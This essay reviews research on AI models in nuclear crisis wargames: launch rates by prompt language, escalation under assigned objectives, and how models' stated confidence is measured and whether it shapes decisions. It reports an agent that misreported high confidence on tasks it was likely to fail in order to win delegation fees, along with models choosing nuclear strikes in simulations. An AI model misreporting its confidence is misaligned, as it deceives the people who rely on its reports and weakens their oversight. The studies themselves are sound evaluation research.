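Two of o3's explanations illustrate how this can happen. In both, o3 writes that the options have the same average payoff and that ESCALATE fails 75% of the time and could cause casualties. In a loss version, it adds that negotiating would reward the other side's incursion, and it chooses MATCH. In a version about gaining territory, it calls risk "the decisive variable" and chooses NEGOTIATE. It describes the gamble almost identically each time but weights the danger differently. Two examples can't establish how common this is, but they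 show that a correct statement of the risk is compatible with either choice.

Changing the language of the prompt had much larger effects in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent's 2026 study of nine models. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game with no possible retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination 30 times, with the model's side losing, level or winning. These are some of the launch rates:

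| Model and position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Using Japanese made the three Claude models more restrained, and did the same for Gemini Pro when its side was winning. The other five models launched in most runs regardless of language. French had no consistent effect across models. It stopped Sonnet from launching when Sonnet's side was already winning, but it made Gemini Pro launch every time and made escalation more common in Payne's border dispute.

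The language Sonnet reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the prompt. When Touchent gave Sonnet the winning scenario in English and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. When he told it to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, it launched in 37%. With no instruction about which language to reason in, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs, so the instruction itself also had an effect.

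The models' talk changed along with their choices. With its side winning, Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80% of the Japanese runs and 93% of the French ones, but only 43% of the English ones. Touchent's word list covers morality, human suffering and excessive force. Within the English runs, where the prompt was identical each time, the words and the decisions lined up as follows:

| Sonnet, English, winning | Launched | Held back |
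|---|---|---|
| Used moral vocabulary | 1 | 12 |
| Did not | 11 | 6 |

Sonnet therefore launched in 8% of the runs with such words and 65% of those without them. Payne's tournament lacks this kind of comparison. It is the best evidence in these simulations that a model's words can correlate with restraint.

This is still weak evidence that the words predict the decision. Touchent drew up the word list after reading the responses, and some of the words, such as "disproportionate", nearly amount to a decision not to launch. More importantly, the prompt asked for the action first and the reasoning second. Sonnet may have thought about the moral cost in hidden reasoning beforehand, but the text Touchent searched came after the choice. Touchent argues that the words reflect a way of reasoning rather than a later justification, but accepts that the data can't establish causation. The order of the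 response makes a later justification more plausible than Touchent allows.

There were also exceptions in both directions. In an English run where its side was losing, Sonnet wrote, "The question is moral, not strategic", and launched. In Japanese, Gemini Pro usually held back when it was winning, but it said a launch was unnecessary and conventional forces were enough, so a search for moral language would have missed this restraint.

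### Giving the players a goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson examined whether the rules of the game cause escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. When the players set their own aims, they carried out demonstration nuclear tests but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the tests. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

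League and Dawson suggest that the objective drives escalation, rather than the model's disposition. Panda and Reddie had attributed it to training on writing about coercion and deterrence. Both could be right, since an objective may prompt a way of thinking that the model learned in training. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't settle the matter. Their game also let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne's had a fixed menu, so the menu could be another cause. Running the game with and without an objective, and trying both a menu and free moves in each case, would help separate the two effects.

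If the objective is what matters, players who warn of danger should show restraint more often when they set their own aims than when they have orders to win. Researchers could test this by recording what players say about danger before each move, with and without orders to win.

### A benchmark of answers

The company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy instead of using a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios on crisis escalation, arms control, and whether countries should acquire nuclear weapons or stop others from doing so. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, then gave each prompt to eight models five times.

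In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its responses. The models gave a nuclear answer 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some prompts added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. This made nuclear answers significantly more common for three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

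The benchmark measures what a model recommends rather than how it acts during a crisis. The model gives one recommendation, no opponent responds, and it doesn't have to deal with the result on a later turn. Jensen and colleagues state that the format is "not an approximation of use". GPT-5.2's benchmark answers would have been a poor guide to its choices in Touchent's board game. It was among the models that almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but in the game it launched in at least 93% of runs in every language and position. For the game, GPT-5.2 was instructed to win, and the prompt ruled out retaliation.

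All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues have published the responses, each with a short rationale, so researchers could take the prompts with mixed answers and check whether a model's rationales mention danger more often when it avoids the nuclear options. The order of the options changed between runs and there were only five runs per prompt, but pooling many prompts would help.

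### What such games can show

Supporters of these games mostly value them as stress tests, which put a system under pressure to find out how it fails. Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that they can help identify where AI might dangerously influence human decisions about nuclear weapons. League and Dawson point out that games with human players are too expensive to repeat often enough for good statistics. Models can play the same crisis hundreds of times with one detail changed. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie accept that AI companies could use Payne's results to improve model training, but they think the results offer little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control.

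*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 argument by Garry Brewer and Bruce Blair that computer simulations may mislead policymakers because they can't capture the complexity of a real crisis. It also cites Emery's 2021 finding that computer-assisted wargames can lead to more rational play but also more nuclear use. One explanation Emery gave was that the computer models gave too little weight to the nonmaterial harms of war. Payne's scoring rule has the same weakness because it ignored deaths.

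The main dispute is over whether good behaviour in a game could support using a model for real decisions. That would require a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A Carnegie Council article (2024) argues that military use should require guarantees about behaviour at a minimum, and that current methods can't provide them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating prompts and varying the country and framing, but warns that these steps alone would not show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions.

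Stress tests are still largely useful despite these criticisms, because finding a failure takes less evidence than ruling one out. A single unprovoked strike shows that a model can behave that way under some conditions, and gives its developers something to investigate. If a model passes every test, that result applies only to the conditions tested. League and Dawson's first two versions alone would have suggested that their players could handle a nuclear crisis, but a new objective was enough to change that.

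## How a model's reports of its own confidence are tested

In Payne's tournament, Claude wrote that it might be under-weighing the risks of escalation. Nobody can mark that claim right or wrong, because it includes no probability and no event that will or won't happen. "I may be overconfident" has the same defect, and the word "may" is so weak that the sentence stays true even if the model's judgement turns out to be excellent.

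To test a model's confidence, a researcher has to ask it for a prediction that can be checked by a set time, and record the model's stated probability before the outcome is known. The model could write, "I am 70% sure that the opponent's next action will be within two rungs of my forecast." One such statement proves little, because well-calibrated 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. If the model makes a hundred of them and only 45 come true, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

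Numerical forecasts also make it possible to test whether a model's caveats are informative. A model should lower a 70% forecast that it rates as too high. If it adds a caveat and leaves the figure at 70%, either the figure already includes the doubt or the doubt had no effect on it. The caveat is informative if 70% forecasts that carry it come true less often than 70% forecasts that don't.

### Four measures on ten forecasts

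Suppose three models make the same ten forecasts, and four are right. The models differ only in their stated confidence. The bold model states high confidence in every forecast, the flat model states the same confidence each time, and the corrected model ranks the forecasts in the same order as the bold model but with lower confidence.

| Forecasts | Right | Bold | Flat | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
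| 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 to 10 | 1 of 5 | 70% | 40% | 20% |

Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the success rate. The bold model averages 80% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so it is overconfident by 40 points. The other two average 40% confidence and are not overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between stated confidence and success rate across bins of forecasts with similar stated confidence, with fuller bins given more weight. The bold model's gaps are 30 points in the 90% bin and 50 points in the 70% bin, so its ECE is 0.40. This equals its overconfidence only because both gaps are in the same direction. A model that said 20% on the first five forecasts and 60% on the last five would have no overconfidence, since its errors cancel, but its ECE would also be 0.40. If all ten of that model's forecasts were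 in one wide bin, its ECE would be zero. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the result depends on the choice of bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right forecast counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the bold model, this gives (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.37. Lower is better, so the bold model does worse than a model that always gave 50%, which would score 0.25. Exaggeration can't improve the score on average, because if the true chance is *p* and the model states *c*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is smallest when *c* equals *p*.

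Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks its right forecasts above its wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly picked right forecast had higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The bold model's four right and six wrong forecasts make 24 pairs. The right forecast has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

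| Measure | Bold | Flat | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 40 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct forecasts from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside the other measures for this reason. An overseer with time to check five of the flat model's ten forecasts would have to pick them at random and would catch three of the six errors on average. Checking the five forecasts with the bold model's lowest confidence would catch four.

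A formula Murphy published in 1973 expresses the Brier score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far the success rates of the confidence groups spread around the overall rate, and uncertainty depends only on the mix of outcomes. The bold model's score is 0.17 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.37. The corrected model has the same resolution, 0.04, but its reliability term is zero. This correction requires only a record of past results, but no rescaling can turn the flat model's forecasts into a useful ranking.

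In a recent mathematics test, a model overestimated how many problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9. Its Brier score was 0.35 and its AUROC was 0.71. It solved 24% of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the rest.

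The gap in that test is probably somewhat inflated. The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or above, which favored problems whose chances it had overestimated. Even a forecaster with random errors in both directions would look overconfident on such a list. But I would not expect selection to account for 45 missing proofs. The ranking result is less certain because it depends on nine successes, several of which shared a proof idea.

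### Coding agents before, during and after a task

For agents, the forecast is about whether the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automated tests checked whether each fix worked. Separate copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success, so the estimates are not reports by the agent that did the work.

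Some copies gave an estimate before the attempt, when they could read the problem and the code but not run or change anything. Others saw the record of the attempt up to the quarter, half or three-quarter mark. The rest reviewed the finished fix, and were asked either just to judge it or to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
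| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Among the ordinary reviews, Gemini's had the widest gap, with an estimated success rate of 77% against a true rate of 22%. For all three models, the estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary reviews, although the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix raises the reviewer's confidence. On one task, a copy of the model estimated a 45% chance of success in advance because of uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting. Another copy estimated 82% after seeing a tidy fix, but the fix failed.

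The evidence for this advantage is weak, because none of the differences is statistically significant. Claude's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78 for estimates made before the task and from 0.42 to 0.67 for those made after it. Gemini's advance estimates were so close to 100% that there was almost no variation to rank.

The estimates the models made during the work are the most direct evidence of stated self-doubt. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 37% to 17% as the attempts went on, ending below its true success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. An overseer who stopped an agent whenever its doubts grew would therefore have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going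 to fail.

Asking the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average confidence. In one case, an ordinary review gave 85% to a one-line fix that fetched a missing piece of data. The bug hunt found that another part of the program would still leave the data out of its output, and gave the fix 25%. That fix failed too. But GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on successful fixes (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). A standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews did far better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on the failed fixes, as they should, but the samples were again too small to be sure. The bug hunts also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary reviews.

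The models' overconfidence doesn't seem to come from favouring their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes at 74% and Gemini's at 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own, and GPT's fixes passed more often in the main experiment.

Results may differ when an agent reports on its own work as it goes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call on an easier set of software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of the growing doubt in Claude Opus 4.5. The models and tasks also differed, so the change of viewpoint may not be the cause. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their tasks at the end than at the start.

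Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could solve half. After eight contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, and it accepted or declined contracts roughly in line with that inflated estimate.

Confidence at the end of a task can be more informative than it is in coding. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open models through difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. The models' confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal did better than 0.60 halfway through. Agents often dropped one line of search for another, so an early estimate might refer to a path they later abandoned. The contrast with coding may come from the tasks. An agent that finds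 a page matching every clue has good evidence that it is right, while a neat code fix can still fail a test the agent never saw. In a crisis, the overseer wants a warning before the last move, when little of this evidence is available.

### Training confidence on outcomes

Developers can also reward a model for better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in text versions of household chores, puzzle games and online shopping. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of completing the task. After the attempt ended, each step received a reward based on 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This formula is one minus the Brier score, so honest estimates receive the highest reward on average. In the main experiment, the agent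 practised on live household chores, with six attempts at each.

Four versions of the reward cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the share of chores completed stayed at about 20%. Much of that improvement came from a drop in average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which better matched how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts take more steps. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054 on the Brier measure, so the worst of them did no better than an agent that always reported the same confidence.

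Ranking also improved, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%.

Such a gain can come from better telling easy tasks from hard ones, or from better telling successful attempts at the same task from failed ones. An agent whose stated confidence is 90% on every attempt at an easy task and 10% on every attempt at a hard one will have a high overall AUROC, but its confidence won't help decide which of six attempts at a task of medium difficulty to stop. Hathidara therefore measured ranking between tasks separately from ranking between attempts at the same task. Between tasks, early AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one of the four increases was statistically reliable. Within a task, it was 0.61 before training and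 between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no reliable change.

The trained agent had learned to recognise earlier which chores it would fail. Its ranking had already improved at the first step, before it received any feedback and when every attempt at a chore still looked the same. The training method helps explain this, because when all six attempts at a chore end the same way, the reward raises or lowers confidence on that chore as a whole, and the agent learns nothing about what separates a good attempt from a bad one.

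The evidence against a gain within tasks is thin, however, because only 7 to 13 chores had both successes and failures before and after training. In the puzzle games, confidence became better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones over the first three steps, but Hathidara found no such gain over whole attempts. Longer episodes also make confidence harder to evaluate. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than its trained confidence did in two of the three settings.

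Similarly, in a crisis, an agent with this training might report low confidence in every run of a first-strike scenario because such scenarios usually end badly. Those reports could help someone decide whether to use the agent in such scenarios at all. But a supervisor already in the crisis needs to know whether the current run is going wrong, and the household experiment gives little reason to expect the training to provide that.

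### Forecasting real events

Models do much better when they forecast events in the outside world. ForecastBench is an ongoing competition to forecast economic data, conflicts and other events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

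The leading forecasting systems search for news and combine several models. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models without such help, giving them only the wording of 3,000 questions from a prediction market. The models did little better than always stating the overall frequency of "yes". On recent questions, that constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better), and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

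Models can also be underconfident. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches using web search. All four were underconfident, in that their top picks won more often than they predicted. Favourites did slightly better than the betting odds implied, so this may reflect an unusually predictable tournament. The models' probabilities also followed the odds almost exactly, and none of the models had a better Brier score than the market, so their good calibration may come largely from the bookmakers' odds.

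Ding and colleagues then told the models each score and asked them to judge their own forecasts. Gemini called 86% of its wrong picks incorrect, while GPT-5.5 called only 36% of its wrong picks incorrect and often chose "partially correct" instead. The two models were about equally accurate, so a model's willingness to admit error seems to be a poor guide to how many errors it makes. GPT-5.5's milder verdicts may also be reasonable, since a team given a 55% chance of winning should often fail to win.

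A general confidence rating can be useful even if it isn't a probability. In another football test, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the result the models considered most likely was right 50% of the time in the matches where they were least confident and 73% of the time where they were most confident. Here too, the models' confidence mostly distinguished easy questions from hard ones. Results also vary a lot between models. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on two.

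### Games with an opponent

The few calibration results from strategic games are less encouraging. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a version of chess in which players can secretly change which of their pieces is royal, and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it at least a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right once. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in four of eight such cases, too few to judge its calibration.

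After the opening, none of the methods Joshi tried reliably beat assigning equal probability to every option, even with access to the game's internal records. The model's failure to find the piece is therefore understandable, but a calibrated player would have spread its probabilities evenly. Flash-Lite won one game by capturing a piece to which it had assigned zero probability, so the result alone would have wrongly suggested good judgement.

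Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested a language model's forecasts about opponents that learn. In a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, computer opponents adjusted to the other player's habits, and the program recorded exactly what they expected. GPT-5.4 read the histories of 24 matches and estimated what the opponent expected the other player to do. Its squared error was about twice that of a constant guess. In a smaller test, giving it the opponent's true expectations raised the share of best choices from 67% to 96%, so it could use the information but struggled to infer it. Better play in this game doesn't prove better forecasting, because a forecast of 51% leads to the same choice as a forecast of 99%.

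A model may also misreport its confidence to gain an advantage in the game. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), an agent earned a fee if a user delegated a task to it. The agent knew its true chance of success on each task, but still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where that chance was low. A researcher who wants a player's honest estimate should therefore collect it privately and make sure it doesn't affect the player's prospects in the game.

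### Why a crisis game is harder

Researchers cannot calculate a Brier score for the forecasts in Payne's tournament, because the players gave no numerical probabilities. In a future tournament, they could ask each player for the probability that the opponent's next action will be a nuclear strike, and score every answer.

Even with one forecast per turn, a tournament the size of Payne's would yield few independent outcomes, because turns in the same game depend on each other. The margin of error on a success rate near 50% would be about 5 points either way if every turn were independent, but about 21 points if all the turns in a game went right or wrong together. Xie and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole matches when they calculate uncertainty, which keeps related decisions together. Forecasts of the gravest events are even harder to check. It would take a great many games to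 find out whether a model that gave all-out nuclear war a 2% chance on every turn was more accurate than one that gave it 10%.

A model's forecasts are also harder to test when its opponent adapts. In Payne's game, both players choose at the same time, so a forecast of the opponent's action on that turn can be scored fairly. But the forecasts that matter most for escalation are often conditional, such as "If I threaten their cities, there is a 60% chance that they will back down." Nobody learns how the opponent would respond unless the player makes the threat, and the opponent may then learn from it and respond differently next time. Researchers can replay the same position with and without the threat if the opponent is a program or model that they can reset. Joshi's opponent was fixed, and its published rules also made it possible to estimate how predictable it was.

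The hardest problem is that there is no agreed way to check whether a decision in a crisis was right. When a coding agent says its fixes are 70% likely to succeed, researchers can compare that figure with how often the fixes pass software tests. In a crisis simulation, they can instead ask the model for the chance of retaliation, of war within three turns, or of losing territory, and check whether it underestimates those dangers. But Claude's worry that it was under-weighing the risks was also about how much they should count against defeat, which recorded outcomes can't settle.

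## Whether the statement influences the decision

A model can be right to doubt its own judgement without the doubt affecting what it does. In Payne's game, Claude wrote that it might be under-weighing the risks and then threatened the opponent's cities. The doubt may have kept it from doing something worse, or it may not have affected the choice at all. To find out, researchers have to change or remove the stated doubt and see whether the decision changes.

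### Three possible relations

A language model's statement of risk may influence its decision, because the model produces each word based on everything it has written so far, including any warning in its reasoning.

The statement and the decision may instead share a cause. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may represent the situation as dangerous and produce both cautious words and actions.

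The statement may instead be a rationalisation, where the model already leans towards an action and the reasons it writes follow from that leaning. For example, a model leaning towards a strike would write about the danger of waiting rather than the danger of war.

| Relation | Delete or alter the warning | Insert a warning | Change the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement feeds the decision | The action changes | The action becomes more cautious | The action changes, mostly through the text |
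| Common internal state | No change | No change | Words and action both change |
| Rationalisation | No change | No change | The action changes, and the reasons follow it |

Editing the statement can't show whether one underlying state produced both the statement and the decision, or whether the statement rationalises a choice the model was already leaning towards, because in both cases the edit should leave the decision unchanged. Collecting the statement before the model is told that it will have a choice helps to separate the two, because there is not yet a decision to justify. A rationalisation can also influence the decision, since it may strengthen the leaning that produced it if it stays in the text.

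### Confidence and declining to answer

The strongest evidence of a link comes from experiments on when models decline to answer factual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases. The analysis excludes a fifth model, Llama 70B, because that model declined only 4% of the time.

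In phase 1, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. The second was a verbal rating, for which the model saw the question and its own answer in a separate prompt and picked one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

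Phase 2 repeated the questions with an extra option to decline. GPT-4o, which had answered 63.7% correctly in phase 1, declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. A 10-point rise in its phase 1 answer probability lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, a far stronger effect than question difficulty had. The fit was still loose, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is perfect prediction.

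Phase 3 was the intervention, and it used only Gemma because it required access to the model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones. They used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector, a direction they could add to the model's activations. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of 500 other questions. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

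This shows that an internal direction controls whether Gemma declines, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The low-confidence questions were therefore ones Gemma had come close to declining, so the vector may partly be a push towards the "decline" option. In a further analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting between declining and the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as declining more or less often.

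In phase 4, the models were told to decline whenever their confidence was below a set threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o decline more, and its phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it declined. But it didn't apply the rule literally. At 80% confidence, it was already as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one.

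Verbal confidence, the measure closest to stated awareness of risk, predicted declining to answer in all four models, even after accounting for answer probability. It did so despite being worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This link between verbal confidence and declining is correlational, because Kumaran and colleagues did not alter a verbal rating to see whether the choice changed. Their causal evidence covers only the steering vector in one model and the instructed thresholds.

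The ratings can't have influenced the decisions, because the models gave them in a separate prompt and could not see them when choosing whether to answer. The models also weren't justifying a decision to decline, because declining was not yet an option when they gave the ratings. The most natural explanation is that a common internal state influenced both. Gemma's activations just before it answered accounted for 39% of the variation in its verbal ratings and 58% of the variation in its answer probabilities. A stronger test would steer the model and then ask for its rating, to see whether the rating changes along with the behaviour.

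Another experiment did change a model's internal state and measure the effect on what it wrote. In *VERS* (2026), a small edit to a reasoning model's activations raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. After a random edit of the same size, the share was 6.5%. A change in internal state can therefore make a model express doubt, but the experiment measured only the next paragraph, not the final answer.

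### Consistent choices from a wrong estimate

A model can act in line with its stated confidence and still choose badly if that confidence is wrong. In the coding contracts offered by Barkan and colleagues, a model wins a dollar if it succeeds and loses a dollar if it fails, so accepting earns 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, where *p* is its chance of success. If a model reports an 80% chance but its true chance is 40%, the reported figure implies an average gain of 60 cents, while accepting actually loses 20 cents on average.

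To check whether decisions fitted the reported estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contract offers by how much money the model had at the time. Within each group, they found the cut-off that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. For every model, nearly all decisions fell on the expected side of the cut-off. The models were also risk-averse, accepting contracts only at better than even odds.

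This consistency may be less impressive than it looks. Barkan and colleagues chose the cut-offs after seeing the decisions, so a model that accepted almost everything would fit a very low cut-off well. The models also had instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so the estimate may have influenced the decision, or both may have come from the same assessment.

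Small changes in stated confidence sometimes came with large changes in behaviour. As failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero. If a risk-averse model's estimates are close to its cut-off for accepting, a slight drop in confidence can make it refuse many offers it would otherwise have accepted.

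Acting consistently on a wrong estimate is a different fault from ignoring a right one. Suppose another model correctly reports a 40% chance and accepts anyway. It also loses 20 cents on average, so its results match the overconfident model's. Better calibration would help the overconfident model, because its decisions would follow the corrected number, but it wouldn't help a model that already ignores the right number.

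### Correct reasoning followed by another action

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a model that often failed to use the right number. Gemma 2 27B, a model from 2024, played a game in which each coloured button pays a random reward around a hidden average. Schmied and colleagues told it to follow a standard algorithm that gives each button a score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *n* / *k*)

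Here *n* is the number of turns and *k* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons the player knows little about, and an untried button has an infinite score. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate each button's score and press the button with the highest score.

Over 64 games of 50 turns, the model's calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this last figure at 64%.)

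The one full response that Schmied and colleagues print suggests that the model goes wrong between calculating its scores and stating a conclusion. The model gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score, pressed green, and explained that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try". This counts as correct reasoning because the grading looked only at which button the calculated scores favoured. But the action matched the model's written conclusion, and anyone who had read that conclusion would have predicted it. One example can't show how often this happened, but the 87% doesn't mean that the model usually stated the right choice and then made another.

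The fault was also fairly specific. When the program made Gemma 2 27B try every button once before choosing freely, the model did almost as well as the algorithm.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train the smaller 2B and 9B versions on their own reasoning. After training, both came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button, and the 2B version tried more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, they report measuring that gap only in the 27B version before this training, and their results after training cover only rewards and exploration.

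*PaperGuide* (2026) reports results for a 7B model before and after it was trained to read scientific papers. In a similar game with three buttons, when the model's reasoning was correct, it chose the correct action 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% after. Random pressing would give 33%. Even after training, the model reasoned correctly on fewer than one step in six, so most of its mistakes began in its reasoning.

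### Editing the reasoning

Deleting a model's reasoning can test whether that reasoning influences its choice, but the deletion can also disrupt the model in other ways. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more, so these changes alone don't show that the model relied heavily on what it had written. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought decisions closer to the usual ones, so the content had a modest effect.

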